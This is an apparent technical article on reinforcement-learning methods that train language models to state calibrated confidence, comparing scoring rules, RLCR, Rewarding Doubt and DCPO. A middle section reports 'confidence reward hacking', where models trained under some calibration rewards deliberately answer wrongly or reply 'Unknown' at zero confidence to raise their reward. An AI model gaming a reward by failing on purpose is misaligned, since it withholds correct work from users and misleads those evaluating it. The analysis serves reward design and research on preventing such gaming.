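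*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that all strictly proper scores split in this way. The split is informative only if several answers share the same confidence value. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the reliability term equals the whole score when every value is different. This is rarely a problem with stated confidence, since language models tend to write a few round numbers.

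*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the loss differently, according to what information the stated number preserves. Of the 0.24 lost by the model that always states 0.6, none comes from miscalibration, 0.09 comes from discarding the difference between easy and hard questions, and 0.15 is irreducible given the information available to the model. Adjusting the numbers after training, for example by moving every 0.95 to 0.6, can remove only miscalibration. To recover the 0.09, the stated number has to reflect more of the available information. Reducing the 0.15 requires new information, such as a way to notice the misprints in the earlier example.

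A model that starts at 0.95 confidence on every question can improve most easily by moving to 0.6 on all of them. This gains 0.12 and requires no insight into any particular question. Telling harder questions from easier ones gains another 0.09, but the model needs some sign of difficulty it can use.

Training can correct a model's average confidence without teaching it which answers to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that a calibration reward reduced ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model shifted probability between a few confidence values it already used often until the average was about right. The paper attributes this to the models' tendency to state high confidence before training, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that a model writes.

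### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* came before RLCR and shows that a calibration reward can teach a model to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model first wrote an answer, which training treated as fixed text, and then rated its confidence with a whole number from 0 to 10. Only this number earned a reward, based on the logarithmic score. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, they kept the probability used in the score slightly inside 0 and 1. They compare the reward to a betting game, in which a high number is a large stake on the answer.

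ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as expected, because the training did not change the answers. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. Afterwards, its stated confidence covered a wider range, including low values.

The rise in AUROC is the more informative result, because replacing one habitual confidence number with another could not have produced it. The training also didn't teach the model any trivia, so the model must already have had some internal sign of which answers were likely to be wrong, which it had not used when stating its confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues reach the same conclusion, which agrees with earlier evidence that the internal activity of language models carries information about whether a statement is true.

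They repeated the experiment with four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. After training, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.91, and ECE between 0.03 and 0.15. The smallest model, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, had both the highest AUROC and the highest ECE, so it was the best at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, but its stated confidence was the furthest from its actual accuracy. Questions with several right answers were harder. On these, the original Llama model's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69.

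### Training answers and confidence together

A calibration reward cannot improve answers that are frozen. RLCR trains answers and confidence together. Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet had instruction training. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A further reward encouraged it to follow this format. They used GRPO with 32 attempts per question but left out the division by the standard deviation, the step that drove predictions to extremes in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation.

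One model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. Another trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which software can mark almost without error. The table compares the models' results on similar questions they had not seen. The mathematics figures are averages over three test sets.

| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
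|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Outcome | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | Outcome | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | Combined | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The combined reward made little difference to accuracy. The gap on HotpotQA is nine questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. Calibration improved a great deal, though the comparison somewhat favours the combined reward because the outcome-reward models were not trained to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues prompted them for a number only at test time, by adding a sentence to the end of their output.

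Murphy's decomposition helps show where the improvement on HotpotQA came from. The outcome-reward model's ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate of 37%, which is what a model would get by stating a confidence of 1 every time. Nearly all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.235. So a model could get roughly 0.135 of the total improvement, from 0.37 to 0.21, just by learning its average accuracy. Only about 0.025 has to come from distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

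However, the RLCR model learned more than its average accuracy in training. Two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one of the two relevant paragraphs, while every HotpotQA question in this test included both. A model that had learned only that average would probably have been underconfident on the test, but the ECE was just 0.03. The model used the whole range of confidence values, most often 0.4 to 0.8. Its confidence also varied more between different solutions to the same question than between repeated analyses of one solution, so it depended partly on the particular attempt. The AUROC of 0.69 is also more impressive because the most obvious warning sign, a missing paragraph, never occurred in the test.

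The same calculation gives worse results for two other models that Damani and colleagues trained. On HotpotQA, the combined reward gave OLMo-2-7B an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the outcome reward. But its AUROC was only 0.58, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than if it had stated its average accuracy every time. Qwen3-8B also had an AUROC of 0.58. Its ECE was still 0.23, and its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than if it had stated a confidence of 0.62 every time. A model's ECE can therefore fall a lot even when the model has learned little about which answers to doubt.

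They also tested a version of the calibration-only approach, starting from the outcome-reward model and using the Brier score to train only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy was 62.0% and ECE 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was again 0.24. They suggest that outcome training may have left too little variety in the model's output to learn from, or that answers and confidence are easier to learn together. The much higher AUROC in *Rewarding Doubt* came from a different model and task. A model's confidence may more easily track whether it remembers a fact than whether it has combined several paragraphs correctly.

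### The reward or the written analysis?

RLCR rewards calibrated confidence and also has the model write about its doubts before it states its confidence as a number. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models with and without the instruction to write an analysis.

| Training reward | Analysis at test time | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Average length (tokens) |
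|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 |
| Outcome | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 |
| Combined | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 |
| Combined | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. It reduces ECE by about 0.3 with or without the analysis, while the analysis reduces it by 0.03 to 0.06 and more than doubles the length of the output. These comparisons change only the instructions at test time. The RLCR model wrote analyses throughout its training, and it may keep some of what it learned that way when it skips them. A model that never wrote an analysis might have an ECE above 0.09.

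The quality of the analysis also matters. In mathematics, the models' analyses stayed generic and rarely mentioned specific steps of the solution, so Damani and colleagues trained another version to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 without the imitation step, and its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.10. Its accuracy was similar on mathematics, at 72.2%, but lower on unfamiliar tasks.

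One test of whether the analyses contain useful information was to train separate classifiers to predict from a model's output whether its answer was right. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with RLCR outputs, which include an analysis, than with outputs from the outcome-reward model, which do not. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with both. The analysis thus seems to make explicit the signs of error that a large enough classifier could already find in the solution.

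## Can combining the two rewards pay a model to answer wrongly?

As the first section noted, a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets the best possible calibration reward. If calibration is the only reward, a model can exploit this by answering wrongly on purpose, because an honest attempt scores lower unless the model is certain to be right. A model that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence loses 0.09 on average, and one that is right half the time and states 50% confidence loses 0.25.

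Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the answers and training only the confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports experiments in which training also changed the answers. When three small models were trained on the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, their accuracy fell to 1% or less every time. One of them, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, had an ECE of about 0.005 on all four datasets because it was almost always wrong and almost always stated the lowest confidence available.

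The paper calls this *confidence reward hacking*. A model does it by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, or by declining to answer where that counts as wrong, because confidence is easy to calibrate when failure is certain. Adding an outcome reward favors correct answers, but it prevents this hacking only if it is large enough relative to the calibration reward.

### How much weight the calibration reward can have

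Suppose the reward is a − k(q − a)², where k is the weight of the calibration reward. When a model honestly states its success probability p, the average squared difference is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 1, as in Damani and colleagues' combined reward, this simplifies to p², which is never negative and rises with p. With k = 2 it becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0 in both cases.

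| Chance of being right | Honest answer, k = 1 | Honest answer, k = 2 | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

With k = 2, the model therefore earns more reward by writing nonsense than by trying when it would fail the question more than half the time. For any k above 1, failing deliberately earns more reward than trying when p is below 1 − 1/k, which is 9% for k = 1.1 and 67% for k = 3.

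In the k = 2 column, the expected reward also falls before it rises. Up to p = 0.25, getting better at a question lowers the reward, because the model moves from near-certain failure towards uncertainty. From 0.25 to 0.5, getting better raises the reward, but trying still earns less than giving up. A model that could eventually master a type of question may therefore never do so.

An answer given with a confidence of 0.1 shows the cause most clearly. With k = 2, the reward is −0.02 if the answer is wrong and −0.62 if it is right, so a right answer earns 0.60 less than a wrong one. With k = 1, the reward is −0.01 if the answer is wrong and 0.19 if it is right.

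### Which rewards are safe

Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward is highest when a model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence honestly. The formula from the last section, p² − (q − p)², implies the same result.

Their result extends to other proper scoring rules if, at every confidence level q, the bonus for a right answer exceeds the extra calibration penalty for being right instead of wrong. Under the Brier score, this extra penalty is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q. It approaches 1 as q approaches 0, so a bonus of 1 is just sufficient.

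*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* covers a wider class, in which the bonus itself can depend on confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The paper proves that, for smooth functions, a reward is free of the loophole exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Raising the confidence slightly must change the two rewards in a fixed ratio. The gain if right and the loss if wrong must be in the proportion (1 − q) to q. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, the loss has to be four times the gain, so the two cancel out if the model is right 80% of the time.
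- Higher confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one.
- As confidence approaches 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two make honest confidence optimal. The third makes being right worthwhile, because an honest model's expected reward has slope f(p) − g(p), the gap between the two rewards at confidence p. If the gap is not negative at the lowest confidence, it is not negative at any higher confidence, since f does not fall and g does not rise as confidence increases.

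The plain outcome reward also meets these conditions, although it rewards honest and dishonest reports of confidence equally. Honesty is the only best policy if the gain and the loss in the first condition are also never zero.

A model can game the reward in any range where the expected reward falls as its success probability p rises, because it can always lower p, though it cannot raise p at will. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right can reduce this to 10% by writing nonsense two times out of three.

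The paper also links these conditions to the bets in the last section, where a model accepts a bet at each threshold below its confidence. Every reward that meets the conditions is a weighted combination of these bets plus a fixed amount that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. A designer can weight the thresholds differently to penalize some errors of confidence more than others, without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly.

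### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score fails the third condition. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). At a confidence of 0.01, a right answer earns −3.6 and a wrong one earns −0.01. The penalty for being right at low confidence has no limit, so no fixed bonus can always outweigh it. Under this reward, a model gains by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%, compared with 50% for the Brier score with k = 2.

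Giving the logarithm a smaller weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At a weight of 0.5, a right answer earns less than a wrong one at confidences below 0.12. At a weight of 0.1, this happens only below about 0.00005, which hardly matters in practice.

Clipping, or setting a lowest and a highest confidence, removes the problem completely if the weight is also small enough. In the paper's experiments, the model wrote a whole number from 0 to 100, and the training program converted it to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer at the lowest confidence earns 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less. With the same limits but a weight of 1, the right answer would earn −4.3 and the wrong one −0.005, so the model would still earn more by answering wrongly.

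### What the models did

According to the paper, Damani and colleagues had also tried rewards with this loophole but found no concrete evidence of gaming when they trained answers and confidence together. The new experiments tested Qwen 2.5 on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Google's Gemma 4 E2B each trained on some of these datasets. As in Damani and colleagues' work, the training did not divide by the standard deviation.

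The clearest evidence comes from HotpotQA-Modified, which removes relevant paragraphs from some questions, as Damani and colleagues did. Easy questions keep both, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5, with AUROC and Brier score calculated over all questions.

| Training reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | AUROC | Brier score |
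|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Outcome and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Outcome and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Outcome and log, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Outcome and log, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Of the four combinations, only the two with a usable loophole reduced accuracy, and they reduced it more on harder questions. With k = 2, the model failed to answer correctly 16% of the easy questions it could otherwise have answered, 45% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. With the logarithmic score at weight 1, where giving up earns the higher reward on more questions, those figures rose to 68%, 85% and 90%.

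The gaming did earn a higher reward. Scored by the k = 2 reward, the model trained on it averages about 0.05, while the model trained with k = 1 averages about 0.01, even though the k = 1 model is right far more often. By the end of training, Qwen 2.5 sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Qwen3 behaved similarly. After training with k = 2, it declined to answer 53% of the hard questions and 3% of the easy ones, as judged by a second model, compared with 6% and 0.2% after training on the outcome reward alone.

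The models that exploited the reward look best when judged only by their confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score at weight 1 has by far the highest AUROC and the lowest Brier score in the table, because it gave answers that were sure to be wrong in place of ones that might have been right. A calibration result therefore means little without the accuracy. Subtracting the Brier score from the accuracy gives the average k = 1 reward and corrects the ranking. The k = 1 model gets 0.21, the k = 2 model 0.17 and the logarithmic one 0.05.

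### Gaming that did not happen

The loophole did not always lead to gaming. On the original HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 reached 65.1% accuracy with k = 2 and 64.7% with the logarithmic score at weight 1, compared with 65.7% for the outcome reward. A model can game the reward selectively only if it can identify the questions it will probably fail, and Qwen 2.5's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Because its average chance of being right was about 65%, it may have had little to gain from gaming.

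This does not explain the results on BigMath. The model's confidence was informative and a third of the questions were hard for it, yet its accuracy with k = 2 was 67.1%, almost the same as the 67.4% with the outcome reward. Its k = 2 reward on the hard questions averaged −0.10, so it would have earned more reward by failing all of them on purpose. With the logarithmic score, accuracy fell by only 4 points. But on DeepMath-103K, the k = 2 and logarithmic rewards both drove the same model's accuracy to zero, compared with 42.4% for the outcome reward.

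The choice of model mattered too. Qwen3 did not collapse on DeepMath-103K under either reward. Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 29.8% with k = 2 but 42.0% with the logarithmic score, even though the logarithmic score should have created the stronger incentive to answer wrongly.

The paper does not establish when gaming occurs. It probably depends partly on whether the model ever gives up during training, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does in some rollouts. "Unknown" is a natural reply when a paragraph is missing, but less natural for a mathematics problem. The starting point may also matter. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 solved about 16% of the DeepMath-103K problems and 25% of the BigMath ones, with very high confidence on both. Giving up may be the quickest way to avoid large penalties unless the model first improves enough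 to make trying worthwhile. The experiments did not test either explanation.

### A weaker push on hard questions

Even with k = 1, the combined reward changes how much a model gains by improving. This follows from the formula, although Damani and colleagues do not discuss it. An honest model's expected combined reward is p², so a small rise in p increases it by about 2p times that rise, while the expected outcome reward increases by the rise itself. Going from a 10% to an 11% chance of being right adds 0.010 to the expected outcome reward but only 0.002 to the expected combined reward. Going from 90% to 91% adds 0.010 and 0.018 respectively. Compared with the outcome reward, the combined reward thus gives a model less for improving on questions it usually fails and more for improving on those it usually gets right.

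For a single attempt, a right answer receives 2q more reward than a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. An overconfident model that states 0.9 on a hard question therefore gets 1.8 more for a right answer than a wrong one, a larger difference than under the outcome reward. The incentive to be right weakens only once the model has learned to state lower confidence, and it disappears at a confidence of 0, where right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0.

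The training algorithm can cancel this effect. If every attempt in a group states the same confidence, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as the outcome reward would. But this division also made predictions too extreme in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

Some of the results on HotpotQA-Modified fit this explanation. Qwen3 was about as accurate on easy questions with k = 1 as with the outcome reward (66.4% and 66.6%), but less accurate on medium questions (39.8% and 43.4%) and hard ones (18.9% and 21.3%). The model declined to answer 27% of the hard questions before training, 25% after training with the combined reward, and 6% after training with the outcome reward. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 also reached only 26.4% accuracy with a reward that has about half the push at very low confidence, compared with 40.6% with k = 1. For Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA-Modified, however,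 k = 1 and the outcome reward differed by less than a percentage point, so the effect is often small.

### Keeping every right answer ahead

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of accuracy in models trained to answer questions with a search engine. It compares an outcome reward, the combined reward with k = 1 and k = 1/3, and a new *margin-separated* reward. The table gives accuracy and ECE on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

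| Model | Outcome | Combined, k = 1 | Combined, k = 1/3 | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.53 | 22.3%, 0.09 | 44.5%, 0.31 | 45.5%, 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.36 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 67.7%, 0.28 | 69.3%, 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.45 | 28.5%, 0.12 | 44.2%, 0.27 | 45.5%, 0.27 |

With k = 1, two of the three models lost more than a third of their correct answers while their calibration error fell sharply. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. It resembles the gaming on HotpotQA-Modified, including in AUROC, which was above 0.9 for both models. But Damani and colleagues' theorem shows that with k = 1, a model cannot get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

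The average k = 1 reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score, so it can be calculated from the published results. On Natural Questions, the smallest model averages 0.13 after training on that reward and 0.15 after training on the margin-separated one. Across three models and three test sets, the margin-separated training gives the higher k = 1 reward in seven of nine cases. Training on the k = 1 reward therefore mostly produced policies that scored poorly even on that reward, rather than policies that exploited it.

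The weak incentive to answer correctly at low confidence could explain this. A model that starts out overconfident can quickly reduce its losses by stating confidences near 0, but it then gains almost nothing by being right. Xuan and colleagues point to a related problem in that the lowest reward for a right answer and the highest reward for a wrong one are both 0.

Their margin-separated reward creates a gap between the two:

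- a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q²

A right answer now gets a reward of at least 1, even at a stated confidence of 0, and a wrong answer never gets more than 0, so a right answer always gets the higher reward.

This does not guarantee that honest confidence is optimal. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives a best confidence of

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

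which equals p for all questions only if β₁ = β₂. Xuan and colleagues require only that both be positive. If β₂ is twice β₁, a model that is right 70% of the time earns the most by stating 0.54. If β₁ is twice β₂, it should state 0.82. The first of the three conditions above rules out both cases.

When the two coefficients are equal, the margin-separated reward turns out to be the Brier combination again, with a smaller weight. If both equal β, the reward can be rewritten as

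(1 + β)a − β(q − a)²

Apart from its overall scale, this is the earlier formula with k = β/(1 + β). Setting β = 0.5 gives k = 1/3, the other version Xuan and colleagues tested. Any k below 1 keeps a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and leaves some incentive to answer correctly at every confidence level. The simplest protection against a loss of accuracy may therefore be to give the calibration reward less weight, though this weakens the incentive for honest confidence.

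### Why "reward shaping" is a loose name

People often call any extra reward term "reward shaping", but the classical kind in reinforcement learning comes with a guarantee that calibration rewards lack. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) studied extra rewards based on a *potential*, a number assigned to each situation the learner can be in. If later rewards aren't discounted, the extra reward for each step is the potential of the new situation minus that of the old one.

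For example, a robot looking for a door could gain a point for every metre it moves closer and lose a point for every metre it moves away. Walking in circles adds nothing to its score, because the gains and losses cancel. If the potential at the end of every attempt is fixed at zero, the extra rewards from a given starting point always add up to the same total, so they can help the robot learn faster without changing which policy is best.

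The total calibration reward depends on the model's stated confidence and on whether its answer is right, so it does not cancel in this way. It is also meant to change the best policy. Under the outcome reward alone, the model's stated confidence does not affect its reward. With k between 0 and 1, the best answer stays the same, but only honest confidence is optimal. With k above 1, the best answer to a hard question can be a deliberately wrong one.

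## Which attempts and which tokens get the credit or the blame?

A reward's formula determines which behaviour is best in the long run, but what a model learns from any one question depends on the advantages. GRPO calculates these by comparing several attempts at the question, then applies each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt.

### When every attempt is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question four times and is wrong each time, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The advantages below are calculated as Damani and colleagues do it, by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

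| Confidence | Outcome reward | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | +0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.31 |

The outcome reward is the same for all four attempts, so the model learns nothing from that reward. The combined reward still differs between them and assigns most of the blame to the most confident error. Questions that are too hard for the model can therefore still train its confidence, although they don't teach it the answer.

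How much blame an attempt gets depends on the other attempts in its group. The error at 0.6 gets −0.04 here, but if the other three attempts had all stated 0.9, it would get +0.34, and training would reinforce a wrong answer that the model considered likely to be right. Later groups correct this, because once most attempts state 0.6, an attempt that states less scores above the group average.

The advantage also applies to tokens that have nothing to do with confidence. In the last row, the update makes the number 0.1 more likely, along with the reasoning and the wrong answer before it. Most of this averages out over many attempts, because the model sometimes follows the same reasoning with a higher number, and the update then makes that reasoning less likely. The lasting effect is a push towards reasoning that regularly leads to a better score, such as noticing that a paragraph is missing.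 Until the rest averages out, the confidence scores add noise to the training of the answers.

### A right answer that training discourages

In another group, three of the four attempts are right, one of them by a guess.

| Attempt | Advantage, outcome reward | Combined reward | Advantage, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.99 | +0.53 |
| Right, confidence 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.99 | +0.53 |
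| Right by a guess, confidence 0.2 | +0.25 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.7 | −0.75 | −0.49 | −0.95 |

The outcome reward gives the lucky guess as much credit as the two confident successes. The combined reward gives it 0.63 less, which puts it below the group's average, so the update makes a correct answer less likely.

We can't tell from a single result whether 0.2 was a sensible confidence to state. If guesses like this one are right one time in five, the other four will each earn −0.04, which is close to the highest reward a wrong answer can get.

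The outcome part of the combined reward also affects the confidence tokens. As described earlier, this effect averages to zero but adds noise.

### The risk signal in an outcome reward

The outcome reward ignores stated confidence, but GRPO's advantages do reflect how risky a question is. If a share p of the attempts is right, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantage of a wrong answer is therefore

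(0 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p / (1 − p))

The penalty for an error is largest on questions the model usually gets right, where the error was probably avoidable. In a group of ten with nine right answers, the one error gets −3. With only one right answer, each of the nine errors gets −0.33. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the figures are −0.9 and −0.1, so the pattern still holds.

A model that fails a question nine times out of ten should expect to get it wrong, so it misjudges the risk if it states 0.9 confidence. The outcome reward barely penalizes a wrong answer in this case, whereas the calibration reward gives it −0.81. Under the outcome reward, all the errors in a group also get the same advantage, whether the model was sure of the answer or guessing. This encourages the model to answer as it did in its successful attempts, but not to express doubt.

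### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts confidence

As described earlier, Bereket and Leskovec found that dividing by the standard deviation drives predictions to extremes even under a proper scoring rule. All the predictions in a group concern the same event, so how much their rewards vary depends on whether the event happened. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation when it happens and σ₀ when it doesn't. Dividing by these gives the two cases new weights, and training then aims for

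(p / σ₁) / (p / σ₁ + (1 − p) / σ₀)

instead of the true probability p. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive this target for large groups and for events with any number of outcomes.

The distortion reinforces itself. As the previous section explained, slightly raising a prediction near q increases a proper score if the event happens and reduces it if it doesn't, with the gain and the loss in the ratio (1 − q) to q. If the predictions cluster around a true probability of 0.7, σ₁ and σ₀ are therefore in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7, and the target becomes 0.84. Once the predictions reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and once they reach 0.93, it rises to 0.97. If the true probability is below 0.5, the predictions move towards 0 in the same way.

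This matches the simulation, in which Bereket and Leskovec gave each of 20 categories of question its own random probability of a "yes". Every prediction was at one of the two extremes, so a category with a probability of 0.6 got the same prediction as one with 0.9. AUROC was therefore 0.75, compared with 0.82 without the division. Accuracy, counting any prediction above 0.5 as a "yes", was 75% with or without the division, so someone tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

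In their test on gene-editing experiments, Qwen3-4B had to say whether disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The division also lowered AUROC on this task, from 0.72 to 0.69, again with almost no change in accuracy.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it to search the news and forecast world events, rewarding it with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score, each with and without the division. Whichever score they trained on, the division made both scores progressively worse, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to reliability, the part of Murphy's decomposition that measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The forecasts became too extreme, although in theory the division can also flatten a forecast with several outcomes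 or shift probability between them.

The division still causes problems when a model judges its own answers and a group can contain both right and wrong ones. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time, makes eight attempts, and states either 0.85 or 0.95 at random. Stating 0.95 earns 0.02 more than stating 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.18 less if it is wrong. These differences cancel on average, as they should, because 0.85 and 0.95 are equally far from 0.9.

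In 43% of groups, however, all eight answers are right. The rewards then differ by only 0.02, but if half the attempts state 0.95 and half state 0.85, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1. In a group with one error, the large gap between right and wrong answers makes the standard deviation about 0.6, so choosing 0.95 over 0.85 lowers the wrong attempt's advantage by only about 0.3. The all-right groups therefore dominate and push confidence up. On questions the model usually fails, the all-wrong groups push it down. As a result, training no longer optimizes the combined reward, even though that reward is still proper.

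### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Even without the division, the combined reward makes every token answer for both goals. Ma and colleagues argue that this causes a conflict, at least in an overconfident model. They consider all the responses a model could give to one question, each with its own confidence, and make two assumptions:

- The model's average confidence, C, is higher than its accuracy, P.
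- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

Better calibration then requires a lower C. The most direct way to lower it is to make high-confidence responses less likely, but those are more often right, so accuracy falls. In the paper's terms, the directions of steepest improvement for accuracy and calibration have a negative inner product, so a small step along one direction worsens the other objective.

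A simple case shows a problem with this argument. Suppose half of a model's responses are careful, right and 95% confident, and the other half are sloppy, wrong and 85% confident. Average confidence C is 0.90 and accuracy P is 0.50, which satisfies both assumptions. If the share of sloppy responses rises by 10 percentage points, C falls to 0.89 but P falls to 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.49. If the share of careful responses rises by 10 points instead, C rises to 0.91 and P to 0.60, so the gap shrinks to 0.31 and calibration improves along with accuracy.

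Ma and colleagues define calibration as the match between confidence and the model's current accuracy, but their proof accounts only for the change in confidence. If the loss is the squared gap between C and P, including the change in accuracy makes the inner product

2(C − P) × P(1 − P) × (1 − d)

where d is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since d cannot exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. The original argument fits a method that pulls confidence towards a fixed target better than it fits one that scores each attempt against its own result.

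As the previous section showed, the calibration part of the combined reward strengthens the incentive to answer correctly at high confidence and weakens it at low confidence. The two parts of the reward therefore conflict when the model states low confidence, but an overconfident model mostly states high confidence.

### Separate credit for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), does not depend on this proof. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on the outcome reward, and tokens after it get one based only on a confidence reward. The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the attempt's own grade with the group's pass rate. In the all-wrong group above, DCPO would update only the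 confidence numbers, not the reasoning.

The table shows accuracy and ECE, averaged over five mathematics tests or three programming tests. GRPO here means training on the outcome reward alone.

| Model and task | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4%, 0.25 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3%, 0.22 | 59.8%, 0.14 | 64.5%, 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 14.1%, 0.55 | 10.6%, 0.33 | 14.1%, 0.31 |
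| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4%, 0.29 | 48.2%, 0.19 | 51.5%, 0.17 |

DCPO matches GRPO's accuracy in every row, while RLCR's accuracy is 3 to 5 percentage points lower. DCPO's ECE is only slightly lower than RLCR's, so its main gain over RLCR is in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, DCPO also separates right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.86 on MATH-500, compared with 0.78 for RLCR.

DCPO differs from RLCR in both its confidence reward and its separate advantages. To test the separation by itself, Ma and colleagues removed it from DCPO. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on mathematics fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and its ECE doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. So the separation accounts for most of the accuracy gain in their setup.

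### What counts as a good score for a confidence number?

When the rewards are separated, the group's average is a fair baseline for the answers, because all the attempts start from the same question. It is less fair for the confidence numbers, because each one follows a different solution. The expected calibration reward after a wrong solution differs from the expected reward after a right one, whatever number the model states.

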